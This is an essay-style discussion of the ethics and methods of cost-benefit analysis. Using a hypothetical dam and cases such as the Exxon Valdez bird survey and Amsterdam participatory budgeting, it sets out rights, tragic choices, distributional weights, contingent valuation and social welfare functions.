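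US law includes safety standards, which require a certain level of safety, and feasibility standards, which require as much safety as is feasible. The national limits on soot, which the EPA must set without considering cost, are a familiar example. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, defends both kinds of standard as expressions of deontological commitments. He objects to cost-benefit analysis because the distinctions among persons disappear when the only aim is the highest total welfare. Sen counts more than welfare, but he would still weigh one person's violated right against another person's gain, so the objection applies to him as well.

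A constraint can fail too, because every available option may violate somebody's rights.

### Nussbaum on tragic choices

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum took up such cases in *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000), published in the same journal issue as Sen's paper. She separates the "obvious question" of what to do from the "tragic question" of whether any of the available options is free from serious moral wrongdoing. She argues that cost-benefit analysis helps with the obvious question but not with the tragic one, and that it often hides a tragic situation by suggesting that the obvious question is the only one.

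Suppose that floods regularly kill people in the valley, and that only a dam that would destroy a community can stop them in time. An analysis may show that the dam is much the better choice. Nussbaum could accept that and still hold that the government wrongs the people it moves, because it imposes a burden on them "that no human being ought to have to bear", a phrase quoted in *The fragility of rightness* (van Domselaar, 2014).

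This affects what the government should do next. An ordinary cost requires no further response once the benefits exceed it. But if displacement is a wrong, the government still owes the families something, and it should ask why it had only bad options. Perhaps an earlier government let people build on the flood plain, or never paid for a warning system. Nussbaum values the tragic question mainly because it helps people design a society where such choices arise less often.

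She also thinks every citizen is entitled to a minimum level of certain capabilities, meaning things a person is able to do or be, such as living a life of normal length, being well nourished or holding property. If only some options violate such an entitlement, she sees "an extremely strong case for striking the tragedy-bearing alternatives off the list".

Stein (2009), in *Nussbaum: A Utilitarian Critique*, objects that some people will never reach the minimum however much a society spends on them, so giving them absolute priority could use up enormous sums for very little benefit. Stein also objects that Nussbaum has no rule for choosing between people who are all below the minimum. The second objection matters more for the dam, because a life cut short by a flood and the loss of a home and a community may both fall below the minimum. If they do, rejecting every option that violates an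 entitlement would leave no options.

Nussbaum tends to treat such conflicts as a sign that a society has gone wrong and can do better. She criticised the philosopher Bernard Williams, who doubted that theory could overcome tragedy, for offering "a recipe for social lassitude". Van Domselaar replies that good institutions and good reasoning cannot prevent every conflict, because some come from the limits of technology, a lack of time, or institutions that nobody can change when the choice must be made.

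These objections show that Nussbaum has no complete method for choosing. They don't count against the tragic question, because it was never meant to rank the options. An agency could add it to an ordinary cost-benefit report at almost no expense by stating under each option who would be wronged and what the government would owe them.

### Richardson on revising ends

Richardson, who argues that the standard leaves no room for revising aims, wants more than better weights. In other work he describes specification, in which people make a general aim more definite by "spelling out the ways or circumstances" in which they pursue it.

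Suppose officials start with two conflicting aims, to protect the town from floods and to leave the villagers in their homes. At a hearing, the villagers explain that they could bear to lose their houses but not to be scattered across the district. The officials then restate the second aim as keeping the village together, and look for a site where all 500 people can move together. Sen's iterative valuation would let the officials revise the weight on displacement after seeing the ranking, but here they have changed the aim being weighted and found an option that wasn't in the original table.

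Richardson admits that calling the cost-benefit standard stupid would be unfair if there were no more intelligent way to make political decisions, but he thinks there is one and sketches it. His argument is much weaker against an agency that treats its figures only as information, because the agency can add the new site and recalculate. It is strongest when officials settle the aims and options before anyone has talked to the villagers.

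Van Domselaar thinks specification reduces the number of conflicts but cannot remove them all. If a family wants above all to stay on the land where its ancestors are buried, and the reservoir will cover that land, restating the aim won't resolve the conflict.

### Whose values count when values change

A project that moves people from a village to a city may change what they want. Sen asks whether analysts should judge such a project by the values people held before the move or by those they hold after it.

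The answer can reverse a ranking. Suppose that before moving, people in the valley would regard displacement as a loss of $60,000 each. Ten years later, those who moved have come to prefer town life and regard the move as a gain of $20,000. With the scores from the previous section, the results in millions of dollars are:

| Option | Judged by values before the move | Judged by values after the move |
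|---|---|---|
| Large dam | 15 | 175 |
| Small dam | 40 | 80 |
| No dam | 0 | 0 |

The small dam is better under the earlier values, and the large dam is better under the later ones. Either dam is better than no dam under both sets of values, so Sen's partial ordering rules out building nothing but doesn't settle which dam to build.

There are good reasons to distrust either set of values. The villagers have never lived in a town and may be wrong about it, and children born there later will never have held the old values. But people often come to accept what they can't change. A government that could rely on later approval could justify almost any upheaval that people eventually got used to, even though they would approve only because it had gone ahead.

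Sen separates genuine changes in what people care about from apparent changes that only reflect new circumstances, which are easier to handle. A family that never paid for buses in the village may spend heavily on them in town because its work is now far away. Its values may not have changed, and an analyst can try to predict the new spending in the ordinary way.

Wolcher, in *Senseless Kindness*, adds that values can change before anyone builds anything. The title is the novelist Vasily Grossman's phrase, which Wolcher uses for sudden reversals of preference when people meet face to face. A farmer who wanted the dam might feel differently after an evening with a family that would lose its home. An analyst would then get different figures for the farmer's preference before and after that evening, and the method doesn't show which is correct. Wolcher objects more broadly that cost-benefit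 analysis leaves out how people come to have their preferences. On that view, consulting people shows them respect and can also change the values the analyst is trying to measure.

Sen says he has no great solution, but he still wants analysts to report the problem, if only to make them more modest about what they recommend. They could also usefully ask people displaced by earlier projects whether they would go back if they had a real chance to. Approval is better evidence when it comes from people who could leave, though it would still not settle whether their earlier selves had a right to refuse.

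### Measuring rights and freedom

Respect for a right is easier to measure when the right is written into law. If the law entitles each family to a hearing, an auditor can check whether the hearing took place, and the agency can report the number of violations next to the monetary total. The objection that there is no agreed measure is stronger for freedoms and for other rights.

It is harder to check whether other rights have been respected. Sen uses Kant's distinction between perfect obligations, which fall on a particular person or agency, and imperfect ones, which fall on anyone in a position to help. The dam agency has a perfect obligation to hold the hearing. A family that can't find work afterwards may have a claim to help, but it is much less clear who has failed it. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights*, Sen (2004) acknowledges that many philosophers and legal theorists regard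 the whole conceptual basis of human rights as soft.

Freedom is even harder to measure. Counting options doesn't work, because a family offered ten equally bad flats has less worthwhile choice than a family offered a good flat and a good farm. Someone has to decide which opportunities matter. Nussbaum argues in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* that Sen's approach can support a theory of justice only if it names a definite set of capabilities to protect. Her list has ten headings, including bodily health, affiliation and play.

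The best-known measure in this spirit is the United Nations' Human Development Index, published since 1990, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income per head. It mostly records what people have achieved, so it doesn't distinguish fasting from starving. Health economists in Britain came closer with ICECAP-A, a questionnaire on which adults rate how far they are able to feel settled and secure, to be independent, and to have three other things that matter in life. The answers give a score from 0, for no capability, to 1, for full capability.

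Suppose the average score of the 500 displaced people falls from 0.85 to 0.75 for five years. The loss is 500 × 0.1 × 5, or 250 years of full capability. An agency could use this figure to compare two resettlement plans, but comparing it with the value of irrigation water would require a price for a year of full capability, and there is no agreed price. The questionnaire would also fail to distinguish between the two families at the start of this section if both felt equally secure and independent a few years later, because it measures people's current opportunities and not how the government treated them earlier.

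Agencies value lives without an agreed figure, but economists at least agree on what they are estimating. They don't agree on what a unit of freedom would be. For now, an agency can do more by reporting what choices each family had and whether anyone heard the family's objections than by inventing a price for either.

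## Willingness to pay, compensation and distribution

Agencies have no agreed price for freedom, but they value most other effects roughly as a market would, by what the people affected would pay. Sen grants that this method has merit. If an almond grower offers twice as much for water as a hay grower, officials learn something they couldn't easily find out for themselves. Analysts can also use the offers as relative weights, so officials don't have to decide how much farmers ought to care about water.

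Knowing what people would pay is useful even when it concerns only one family. If a displaced family would pay far more for a plot of farmland than for a city flat, and the government could provide either at the same cost, giving the family the flat is a waste. Sen thinks any sensible method has to respond to preferences in this way. He objects to economists adding up what everyone would pay and treating the total as a measure of what is good for society.

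### Why a dollar counts for less in a poor valley

How much people would pay for something depends on how much they want it and how much money they have. Suppose a reservoir could go in either of two valleys, each with 2,000 people who are equally attached to their homes. Incomes in the first valley are four times those in the second. People in the richer valley would pay $40,000 each to stay, and people in the poorer one $10,000. If the valleys are otherwise alike, the reservoir goes in the poorer one under the standard method.

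Sen also points out that people may care about how a project changes the gap between rich and poor, but they cannot buy a fairer distribution, so market prices omit this concern. The almond grower might gladly accept a smaller dam to spare a poor village, but the price the grower pays for water would not reflect that.

Distributional weights deal with the first problem. With y for a person's income, ȳ for a reference income such as the national median, and ε for the elasticity, the usual formula is:

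weight = (ȳ / y)^ε

The elasticity is the rate at which an extra dollar loses value as income rises. At an elasticity of 1, someone with 1% more income benefits about 1% less from an extra dollar. At an elasticity of 0, all dollars count the same, as in the standard method.

The formula follows from assuming that one more dollar adds y^−ε to the wellbeing of a person with income y. The weight is this amount divided by the same expression for the reference income. With an elasticity of 1, equal percentage gains count equally, so $1,000 for someone who earns $15,000 counts as much as $4,000 for someone who earns $60,000, and the two valleys would tie.

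The table applies the formula to the dam from the first section, assuming that the displaced people have a quarter of the reference income and everyone else has the reference income.

| Elasticity | Weight on the displaced | Weighted loss from displacement, $ million | Net value of the dam at 3%, $ million | Net value at 7%, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 20 | 115 | 29 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 80 | 55 | −31 |
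| 1.4 | 6.96 | 139 | −4 | −90 |

At a 3% discount rate, the dam breaks even at an elasticity of about 1.38. The 2023 US guidance, since withdrawn, used 1.4. At a 7% rate, the dam fails the cost-benefit test at any elasticity above about 0.65.

The incomes of the winners matter too. If the farmers who get the water have twice the reference income, their benefits count for half at an elasticity of 1, and the dam loses $43 million at the 3% rate.

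Adler (2024), in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, describes a more thorough approach, in which the analyst estimates each person's lifetime wellbeing under each policy and uses those estimates to rank the policies. A utilitarian adds up everyone's wellbeing. A prioritarian first adjusts the numbers so that an equal gain in wellbeing counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. There are two separate reasons, then, to favour the poor. An extra dollar may raise their wellbeing by more, and a given gain in wellbeing may matter more when it goes to them. An elasticity of 1.4 could reflect the first reason alone or a mixture of both, so people who disagree about the number may be arguing about different things.

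### Compensation that nobody pays

Economists who leave out weights usually rely on the compensation test, which the dam passes if the winners could compensate the displaced families and still come out ahead. Sen calls such tests "either redundant or unconvincing". If the winners do pay, some people are better off and nobody is worse off, so the dam can be justified without the test. If they don't pay, it is hard to see why the families should be comforted that they could have been paid.

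When the calculation is weighted, the dam's value depends on whether the families are compensated. At an elasticity of 1.4 and a discount rate of 3%, the dam loses $4 million if the families get nothing. If taxpayers on the reference income give them $20 million, and this fully makes up for what they lose, the dam is worth $115 million. Without weights, it is worth $115 million in both cases.

Defenders of the test reply that governments adopt many policies, and that the people who lose from one will gain from others. Suppose each policy gives $300 to a random 60% of the population and costs the other 40% $200 each. After 50 such policies the average person is $5,000 ahead, and fewer than one person in 500 has lost overall. A government that compensated every loser from every policy would spend much of the gain on identifying them.

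This argument works well for small, scattered losses, such as a slightly higher price for cars. It works badly for the dam, because few families who lose a home and a village will gain as much from other policies. The argument also assumes that losses fall at random, but the standard method puts the reservoir in the poorer of the two valleys every time, so its residents could lose from one reservoir after another.

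The other main reply is that taxes and benefits redistribute more cheaply than projects do. Suppose it costs other people $1.50 to give a poor family an extra dollar in cash, because collecting taxes takes money and high taxes discourage some work. An agency that gives the family's gains a weight of 4 could approve a project that costs average earners $3 for each dollar it brings the family. Cash would give the family the same help at half the cost. On this view, agencies should choose the projects with the largest unweighted net benefits and leave fairness to the tax system.

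The arithmetic is right, and it is a strong objection to approving a wasteful project on the grounds that poor people get some of the benefit. But it assumes that the legislature will provide the cash. If the government builds the dam and nobody raises benefits, the families are again left poorer, without the compensation that somebody could have paid. Taxes also depend mainly on income, so they may not compensate a family that has lost its house but earns the same as before. Weights would at least give an agency that wants its dam approved a reason to pay the compensation.

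An analyst who accepts the test must still decide which sums to compare. *Right Numeraire or the Just Weights* (2024) sets out two versions. The first compares what the winners would pay for the project with what the losers would accept as compensation. The second compares what the winners would accept to give the project up with what the losers would pay to stop it.

The two versions can give opposite answers. At a 3% discount rate, the dam is worth $135 million, not counting the cost of displacement. Suppose each of the 2,000 people would want at least $80,000 to leave but could raise only $5,000 to stop the dam. The dam then fails the first version by at least $25 million. It passes the second by at least $125 million, assuming the winners would want at least as much to give up the dam as they would pay to get it. The answers differ because the second version requires the families to buy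 a right to stay that the first assumes they already have.

Viscusi, in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, wants agencies to use willingness to pay unless they can show that figures for willingness to accept are valid. Studies often find gaps between the two that are too large for standard theory to explain, and Sen agrees. Some answers people give about compensation are probably unreliable. But a poor family that can't raise $80,000 can rationally refuse to sell for less, so using only willingness to pay would decide the question of entitlement against the family without discussion.

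### The dispute over distributional weights

Viscusi also makes a detailed case against distributional weights. One objection is that people's choices can't show whether a dollar does more for one person than for another. Economists can infer from a person's choices that each extra dollar matters less to that person than the one before, but the person would make the same choices if all their feelings were twice as strong. Viscusi therefore regards the weighting formula as a judgement about society's aims, and says it was the Biden budget office's judgement, not society's.

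Using one value of a statistical life for everybody already favours the poor. Viscusi estimates that, if people's own valuations rise in proportion to income, the average figure is 1.9 times what a worker at the 10th percentile of income would choose and 1.4 times what a worker at the 25th would choose. Adding distributional weights could therefore count concern for the poor twice.

The final guidance tried to avoid this by exempting deaths. It assumed that the value people place on their own safety rises with income at the same elasticity of 1.4, so weighting each person's own figure would give everyone the same value. Viscusi replies that most US estimates of that elasticity are much lower, around 0.5 or 0.6, though one study found 1.4.

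Because of this difference, the weights can overcorrect when applied to safety. Suppose the average value of a statistical life is $10 million and the true elasticity for safety is 0.6. Someone with a quarter of the reference income then has a personal value of about $4.4 million, which the weight of 6.96 raises to $30 million. Someone with four times the reference income has a personal value of $23 million, which their weight lowers to $3.3 million. Hardly anyone would want an agency to value a poor person's safety at nine times a rich person's, so either 1.4 is too high or the formula shouldn't apply to deaths.

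This is the best of Viscusi's arguments, but it also supports the case for weights. Agencies use one value of a statistical life because they refuse to count a poor person's death for less. They have already decided that willingness to pay should not settle the value of a death, and it is not obvious why it should settle the value of a poor family's home. Leaving weights out still involves a comparison between people, because it amounts to giving everyone a weight of 1, as if a dollar did as much for a millionaire as for a family that struggles to buy food.

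Sen calls the standard method's claims to fairness "mostly bogus" but thinks explicit weights could make them more real. The 1972 United Nations guidelines that Sen helped write already combined willingness to pay with weights.

Professional opinion is divided. According to Viscusi, every past president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis agreed that the 2023 guidance was not a generally accepted economic approach. OMB (2023), the White House budget office, listed many endorsements of the revision, including one from a group of 102 economists, although most of those it quoted were about the document as a whole. It also quoted Viscusi's remark that the draft was "very well done", from the same comments in which he urged OMB to drop the weights. Zachary Liscow and Cass Sunstein (2024) defended weights in the summer issue of the Journal of Benefit-Cost Analysis, and Viscusi argued against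 weights in the same issue.

Viscusi does want agencies to report who gains and who loses, using the same income groups in every analysis. This would do much to settle the practical dispute, because readers could then apply whatever elasticity they thought right, or a range of elasticities, as Sen does with other uncertain values. The smaller dam from the earlier sections displaces 500 people and is worth $70 million before subtracting their losses. If each loses $10,000 and has a quarter of the reference income, that dam is worth having at every elasticity from 0 to 1.4, whereas the large dam is not worth having at the top of that range. The large dam is the better of the two only at elasticities below about 1.06.

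### The survey about birds

Weights can adjust for income only after an effect has a monetary value, and for some effects, people's purchases give almost no evidence of that value. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, gives the example of someone who would make a sacrifice to protect a wilderness they will never visit. Economists call this kind of value passive use value or existence value, and mostly measure it with contingent valuation surveys.

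A bitter dispute over the method began after March 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon expected the government to use a survey to support its claim for damages, and hired economists from the Research Triangle Institute to examine the method. The government's lawyers had first retained one of them, Kevin Boyle, but he and an economist on Exxon's side each preferred to work for the other party, so the lawyers let them swap.

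*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports a survey about migrating waterfowl that die in waste-oil ponds in the southwestern United States. The researchers questioned shoppers at two Atlanta malls. They described a possible federal regulation that would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and explained that oil companies would pass the cost on through higher prices. They then asked shoppers for the most their household would agree to pay each year.

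Each shopper saw one of three versions, which differed only in how many birds the nets would save.

| Birds saved each year | Description given to shoppers | Average payment | Median payment | Answers analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% of the birds on the flyway | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | $88 | $25 | 281 |

A household would thus pay about 4 cents per bird in the first version and about a twentieth of a cent in the last. If 100 million households each paid the average, they would spend $4 million per bird in the first version and $44,000 in the last. A court that based damages on such answers would award nearly the same sum for a small spill as for a large one.

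The answers varied a great deal, so the rise from $80 to $88 could easily be chance. But a rough calculation from the published figures suggests the study was large enough to rule out a big difference. Even at the top of the 95% confidence interval, saving 100 times as many birds adds only about $37 to the average payment. Desvousges later wrote that the team had expected the survey to pass such a simple test and was surprised by the result. The team's companion survey, which compared preventing damage from small oil spills with preventing damage from all spills, gave similar results.

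Exxon had an obvious interest in this finding. The design also made it harder for people to respond to scale, since each person saw only one number and all three percentages sound small. Some people may not have been valuing individual birds. Sen says that if the birds had belonged to a threatened species, it would make sense to pay the same amount in each case to save the species. These birds were not threatened, but he adds that nobody can judge whether such answers are irrational without knowing what people thought they were trying to achieve.

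### Later evidence on whether answers respond to scale

In 1993 an expert panel appointed by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration cited the bird study in its report on such surveys. The panel wanted researchers to test whether answers change with the size of the damage, using a separate group of people for each size. It also recommended asking people to vote yes or no on a measure at a stated price, which soon became the usual format.

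The results since then are mixed. *Diagnosing insensitivity to scope in contingent valuation* analyses a survey about preventing oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway. In the main analysis, the only statistically significant difference in what people would pay involved the very large spill. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* argues that insensitivity to scale is unlikely to be typical of the method, partly because people who answer surveys on public policy notice differences in how the policies are described.

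Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as passing. In economic theory, people should pay more for more of a good thing, but the increase need not be proportional. Someone might reasonably give $25 to save the first 2,000 birds and only a little more for the rest. A very small increase would pass a statistical test if the sample were large enough, but it would do little to reassure a court. Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, therefore examined 111 studies to see both whether the answers rose with scale and whether they rose enough.

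The two sides have not agreed on a standard for "enough". Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, dispute how Desvousges and two co-authors read the evidence. The argument was still going on when Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, admitted one mistake in an earlier criticism of the same three economists, said that correcting it changed nothing, and argued that the other 11 mistakes they alleged were mostly standard practice. Oil money has also continued to fund research on the question. According to Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, the book that contains the review of 111 studies received funding from BP.

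Hausman (2012) argues in *Contingent Valuation* that the problem cannot be fixed, because people have no settled preferences about such things and invent their answers "on the fly". The OECD quotes his conclusion that "no number is still better than a contingent valuation number". Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) reply in *From Hopeless to Curious* that Hausman reviewed the literature selectively, though they claim only that the debate is still open.

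Researchers know more about how far people exaggerate what they would pay. In a foreword to the 2010 edition of the study by Desvousges and colleagues, Boyle cites a review of 28 comparisons between hypothetical and real payments, in which the median overstatement was 35%. When a survey shows each person several levels of damage, the answers tend to vary more with the scale of the damage, but Boyle reports evidence that people may also exaggerate more.

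An overstatement of 35% would be tolerable for many decisions. It is smaller than the difference the choice of discount rate makes for the dam. Insensitivity to scale is worse, because an analyst cannot correct for it by subtracting a known percentage. Hausman's remedy is to leave the number out, but readers tend to treat a missing figure as zero. For the birds, an agency could leave out the survey's dollar figures and report the cost of the nets next to the number of birds they would save.

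### Paying alone for something everyone shares

Sen's own objection is to the survey question. Suppose a survey asks what someone would pay to save all the creatures killed by the Exxon Valdez spill, and the person says $20. Economists who take this answer literally assume that the person would pay $20 if that payment alone would undo the disaster. Sen calls this the "lone ranger" model. No such offer could exist, and Sen says that if he believed his $20 could clean up the spill, he isn't sure anyone should attach importance to what he thinks.

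Sen connects this with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition that the economist Kenneth Arrow set for collective decisions. Under this condition, a choice among available options should not depend on how people value options that aren't available. The survey bases the choice among real policies on how people value a world in which one person's $20 restores the Alaskan coast, which is not an available option.

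The comparison with shopping also fails because people know that saving a coastline takes a joint effort. The amount one person will pay towards it therefore almost certainly depends on what others pay, whereas the amount they will pay for toothpaste doesn't.

Some economists answer that people sensibly interpret the question as asking how much they would contribute if others contributed too. Sen agrees that this is more believable, but the question then leaves out what people most need to know, which is how much others will give. Some people will give only if others do, and some will give less if they expect the rest to pay, since their own share will hardly matter. The same person could honestly say $5 or $100, depending on what they imagine everyone else will give.

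The bird survey comes closer to this second interpretation, because higher prices would affect everybody. But shoppers did not learn what the nets would cost in total or how much other households would pay. While developing the questionnaires, the researchers found that many people tried to estimate what a programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. The researchers treated this as a misunderstanding and reworded the question. But if people saw the nets as a shared expense, estimating the cost was a reasonable first step.

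Adding up the answers also raises a problem. Eric Posner pointed out to Sen that people may offer money out of commitment, without expecting any benefit for themselves. A person might give $50 to protect a whale species because it seems the right thing to do. If a million people do the same, the $50 million total shows how strongly they are committed, but it may not measure a benefit to anyone.

Sen would use questions from social choice theory, which studies how to reach a collective judgement on whole states of society from the views of its members. Such a question describes complete alternatives, including what other people will do. For the birds, one alternative might be that every pond has a net, each household pays $3 a year through higher prices, and 200,000 more birds survive out of 8.5 million. The other might be that prices stay as they are and those 200,000 birds die. People then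 say which the country should choose. Sen thinks a well-designed questionnaire can do this easily.

The yes-or-no votes that the 1993 panel recommended partly meet Sen's concern, provided people know that everyone will have to pay if the measure passes. Economists usually quote different prices to different groups and use the votes to estimate an average willingness to pay, which they can enter in a cost-benefit table. Sen is more interested in how people judge the alternatives themselves.

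That judgement is harder to combine with the rest of an analysis, because a preference for nets over no nets can't be added to the value of irrigation water. Analysts also still need a rule for turning many opinions into one decision. Simple majority voting would not protect the displaced families. If the 200,000 people in the valley below the dam all voted for their own safety, they would outvote the 2,000 above it, however much those families stood to lose.

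## Open valuation or fixed rules: where Sen and Porter pull apart

Sen's 2000 paper opens with a trade-off between "locked-up formulae", which make cost-benefit analysis easier to use, and variable weights, which make it acceptable to more people. Sen mostly favours variable weights. Porter's history points towards fixed rules, because the Army engineers had plenty of freedom to vary their figures and their opponents attacked them for using it.

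Sen and Porter have different objectors in mind. A family may think the $10,000 a person the analyst allowed for displacement is too low, and may also suspect that the agency chose the figure because the farmers wanted the dam. If the agency tries every value from $10,000 to $80,000, it partly meets the first complaint but strengthens the suspicion, since it could then use whichever figure suits it. If the agency replies that $10,000 comes from a manual and applies to every dam in the country, the suspicion weakens, but the family still thinks the figure is too low.

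Sen mostly assumes an honest analyst who wants to get the values right. Porter says much less about which numbers a rule should contain. Sen calls cost-benefit analysis with all the usual requirements "not so much a discipline as a daydream". He also warns that a method can be perfectly consistent and still have glaring faults, as a national manual would if it priced everyone's displacement at $10,000.

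### Five procedures compared

Some methods fall between a single fixed formula and complete freedom. The social welfare function in the table, which Adler describes, ranks policies by people's wellbeing. In participatory value evaluation, citizens choose projects within a public budget.

| Procedure | What it leaves out | Whom the public has to trust | Who can exploit the remaining discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
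| Single net figure | Effects without a price, and disagreement about prices | Whoever wrote the manual | Analysts, through forecasts and baselines |
| Published ranges | A final choice, if the range is wide | Whoever set the ends of the range | The minister, who picks among the remaining options |
| Break-even analysis | The value of the doubtful effect | Whoever estimated everything else | Promoters who understate costs |
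| Social welfare function | Rights and fair treatment, unless they affect wellbeing | Whoever chose the scale and the formula | Experts, since few outsiders can check their scores |
| Participatory value evaluation | Options that officials did not offer | Whoever chose the options and described their effects | Officials beforehand, politicians afterwards |

A single figure can hide wide disagreement. Sunstein's *Risk and Reason* (2002) includes a study of the EPA's limit on arsenic in drinking water. Sinden, in *Cass Sunstein's Cost-Benefit Lite*, points out that by Sunstein's account reasonable people could put the benefits at $13 million, far below the costs, or at $3.4 billion, far above them. Sinden accepts that almost every legal standard leaves room for interpretation, but thinks cost-benefit analysis is worse because its numbers look scientific. With so much room for interpretation,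 the result will favour whoever can afford the best-credentialed economist.

Publishing the whole range would deal with the false precision. But because the range includes both a clear pass and a clear failure, it would also leave the agency free to decide as it liked, which is the freedom Porter's outsiders object to.

With break-even analysis, an agency doesn't have to set the doubtful value. In Sen's partial ordering, the choice between the large and small dams depended on whether displacement costs a person more or less than $43,300. The agency can't change that figure by revising its opinion of village life, but it can by revising its cost estimates. If the large dam overruns its budget by 27% and the small one does not, the figure falls to about $25,300, so an agency that wants the large dam has a reason to forecast low costs for it. The method also becomes awkward when more than one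 value is missing. If nobody can value the prevented deaths either, the break-even point becomes a line of combinations of the two values, and most readers will struggle to say which side of the line their own values fall on.

### Social welfare functions

Jeremy Bentham wanted to judge policies by adding up everyone's happiness. Rose-Ackerman's *Putting Cost-Benefit Analysis in Its Place* traces what became of the idea. Nobody could measure happiness in units that applied to different people, and by the end of the nineteenth century economists had found that they could get the main results of their theory from people's rankings alone. But they could not use rankings to determine whether one person's gain outweighed another's loss. In the mid-twentieth century some economists assumed that society had a function for trading off its members' welfare, until Kenneth Arrow proved that no such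 function could meet a few minimal conditions. On Rose-Ackerman's account, cost-benefit analysis served as a substitute by adding up dollars instead of happiness.

Adler's version of the social welfare function does compare one person's wellbeing with another's. With u for each person's wellbeing, a simple form is:

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

A straight line for g gives the utilitarian ranking, and a curve that rises ever more slowly gives a prioritarian one.

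Suppose the dam lowers the wellbeing of the 2,000 displaced people from 20 to 15 on some agreed scale, and raises that of the 200,000 people in the valley below from 60 to 60.1.

| g(u) | Change for the displaced | Change for the valley below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | −10,000 | +20,000 | +10,000 |
| √u | −1,198 | +1,290 | +92 |
| ln u | −575 | +333 | −242 |

The dam passes easily on the plain sum, barely passes with square roots and fails with logarithms. A legislature could write one of these functions into law, which would stop agencies from picking the one that suited them. The 20 and the 60 would be much harder to establish, because an outsider can check the arithmetic but not whether a displaced farmer's life scores 15.

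Rose-Ackerman complains that Adler says little about how to construct the function, except that g should rise and flatten out. She also doubts that anyone has found a persuasive way to compare people's wellbeing. Adler wants the result to be only one input into a decision. Rose-Ackerman calls even distributional weights "fundamentally misguided", because using them assumes that economists can settle questions of justice. Interest in the alternatives is still growing. Fleurbaey and Hammitt suggest in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?* that unweighted analysis may be falling into disrepute because it favours the wealthy.

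### Citizens with a budget

Mouter, Koster and Dekker (2019) proposed participatory value evaluation because what people would pay privately may not reflect what they want from public policy. The method comes close to the questionnaire Sen asked for, since people see complete alternatives and know that everyone shares the cost. In an early trial with 2,900 Dutch citizens, Mouter and colleagues found that participants preferred flood schemes that combine stronger dikes with space for the river to flood safely.

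A later exercise in the Amsterdam region is more useful here because the researchers also ran an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of the same projects. *Contrasting the recommendations of participatory value evaluation and cost-benefit analysis* (Mouter, Koster and Dekker, 2021) covers 16 projects that the regional transport authority was considering. The projects cost €386.5 million in total, and participants had €100 million to spend. For each project, participants saw the cost, the number of travellers who would save time, the minutes each would save, and the expected change in deaths, serious injuries, noise and trees.

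The researchers varied these numbers from person to person to estimate how much each effect mattered. Participants could leave money for the following year or hand the choice to an expert, which about 15% did. Some could also advise raising or lowering taxes. In all, 2,498 people completed the exercise between June 2017 and March 2018, and the researchers asked them to explain their choices.

For the cost-benefit analysis, the researchers used official Dutch values, including €9 for an hour of travel time and €2.6 million for a death avoided. They discounted at 4.5% over 50 years. The table shows the eight projects that came out best.

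| Project | Type | Net value, € million | Rank in the cost-benefit analysis | Rank from citizens' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway flyover | Car | 106.9 | 1 | 13 |
| Extension of the MacGillavrylaan | Car | 102.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Faster road link in Zaandam | Car | 77.7 | 3 | 15 |
| Extra lane on the Bovenkerkerweg | Car | 75.3 | 4 | 12 |
| Five more traffic police | Safety | 69.9 | 5 | 4 |
| Car tunnel by the Vondelpark | Safety | 46.9 | 6 | 1 |
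| Pedestrian tunnel at Ilpendam | Safety | 26.8 | 7 | 2 |
| Road-safety lessons for children | Safety | 26.1 | 8 | 3 |

The best package under the cost-benefit analysis has a net value of €419 million. The best package by the citizens' choices consists of the two tunnels, the lessons and a bridge for cyclists and pedestrians, and is worth about €121 million at the official values. Choosing the citizens' package would therefore cost the region nearly €300 million by the standard measure, so either that measure omits things people care about or the citizens chose badly.

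The two methods agree closely on safety. The citizens' choices imply that preventing one death is worth as much as preventing 8.3 serious injuries, and the official values imply 8.7. They differ mainly on travel time. At the official values, saving a million minutes every working day is worth about 14 times as much as preventing one death a year, but the amount of time saved had no statistically detectable effect on what people chose. The number of birds saved hardly mattered in the bird survey either. Perhaps people don't value a two-minute saving, or find it hard to picture two minutes multiplied by 70,000 travellers.

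Participants' written reasons show that they knew things the authority did not. At Ilpendam, pedestrians were running across a busy road against the lights to catch their bus, and officials had been unaware of the details. Another 281 participants wanted more traffic police because they thought enforcing the law was right in itself, a reason no standard analysis would count. But 23% of the reasons people gave for one cycle path concerned safety, although the researchers had told them the path would not affect it. These participants may have known the road better than the officials did, or they may have ignored the information.

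The citizens' ranking is also uncertain. Mouter and colleagues estimated the probability that each project would do more for social welfare than keeping the money for the next year. The estimates ranged only from 31% to 56%, and most were close to 50%. They call their evidence indicative, and note that an analysis using values collected specifically for these projects might have come closer to the citizens' view.

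Sen would welcome much of this. It is less clear whether the method would satisfy Porter's suspicious outsiders. *Who is listening?* (de Vries, Mouter and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from seven Dutch exercises on energy policy with 28,000 participants. Researchers designed the options with officials and experts, and governments set the targets. In the two national exercises, participants could not continue until their plan reached 100% sustainable energy by 2050. Many people in the municipality of Wijk bij Duurstede thought the important decisions had already been made, and one wrote, "I feel like I'm being pushed in a certain direction".

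Politicians used the results selectively. An alderman in the municipality of Eemnes told the regional media that residents did not want wind turbines, which was blunter than the report's wording. In Wijk bij Duurstede, councillors questioned whether the process was fair after learning that their own view was less common than they had expected. In the four exercises where participants were asked, between 48% and 60% said they would have more confidence in government decisions if people took part in this way more often. Three of the four researchers have a financial stake in a company that sells such exercises, though they reported these failings themselves.

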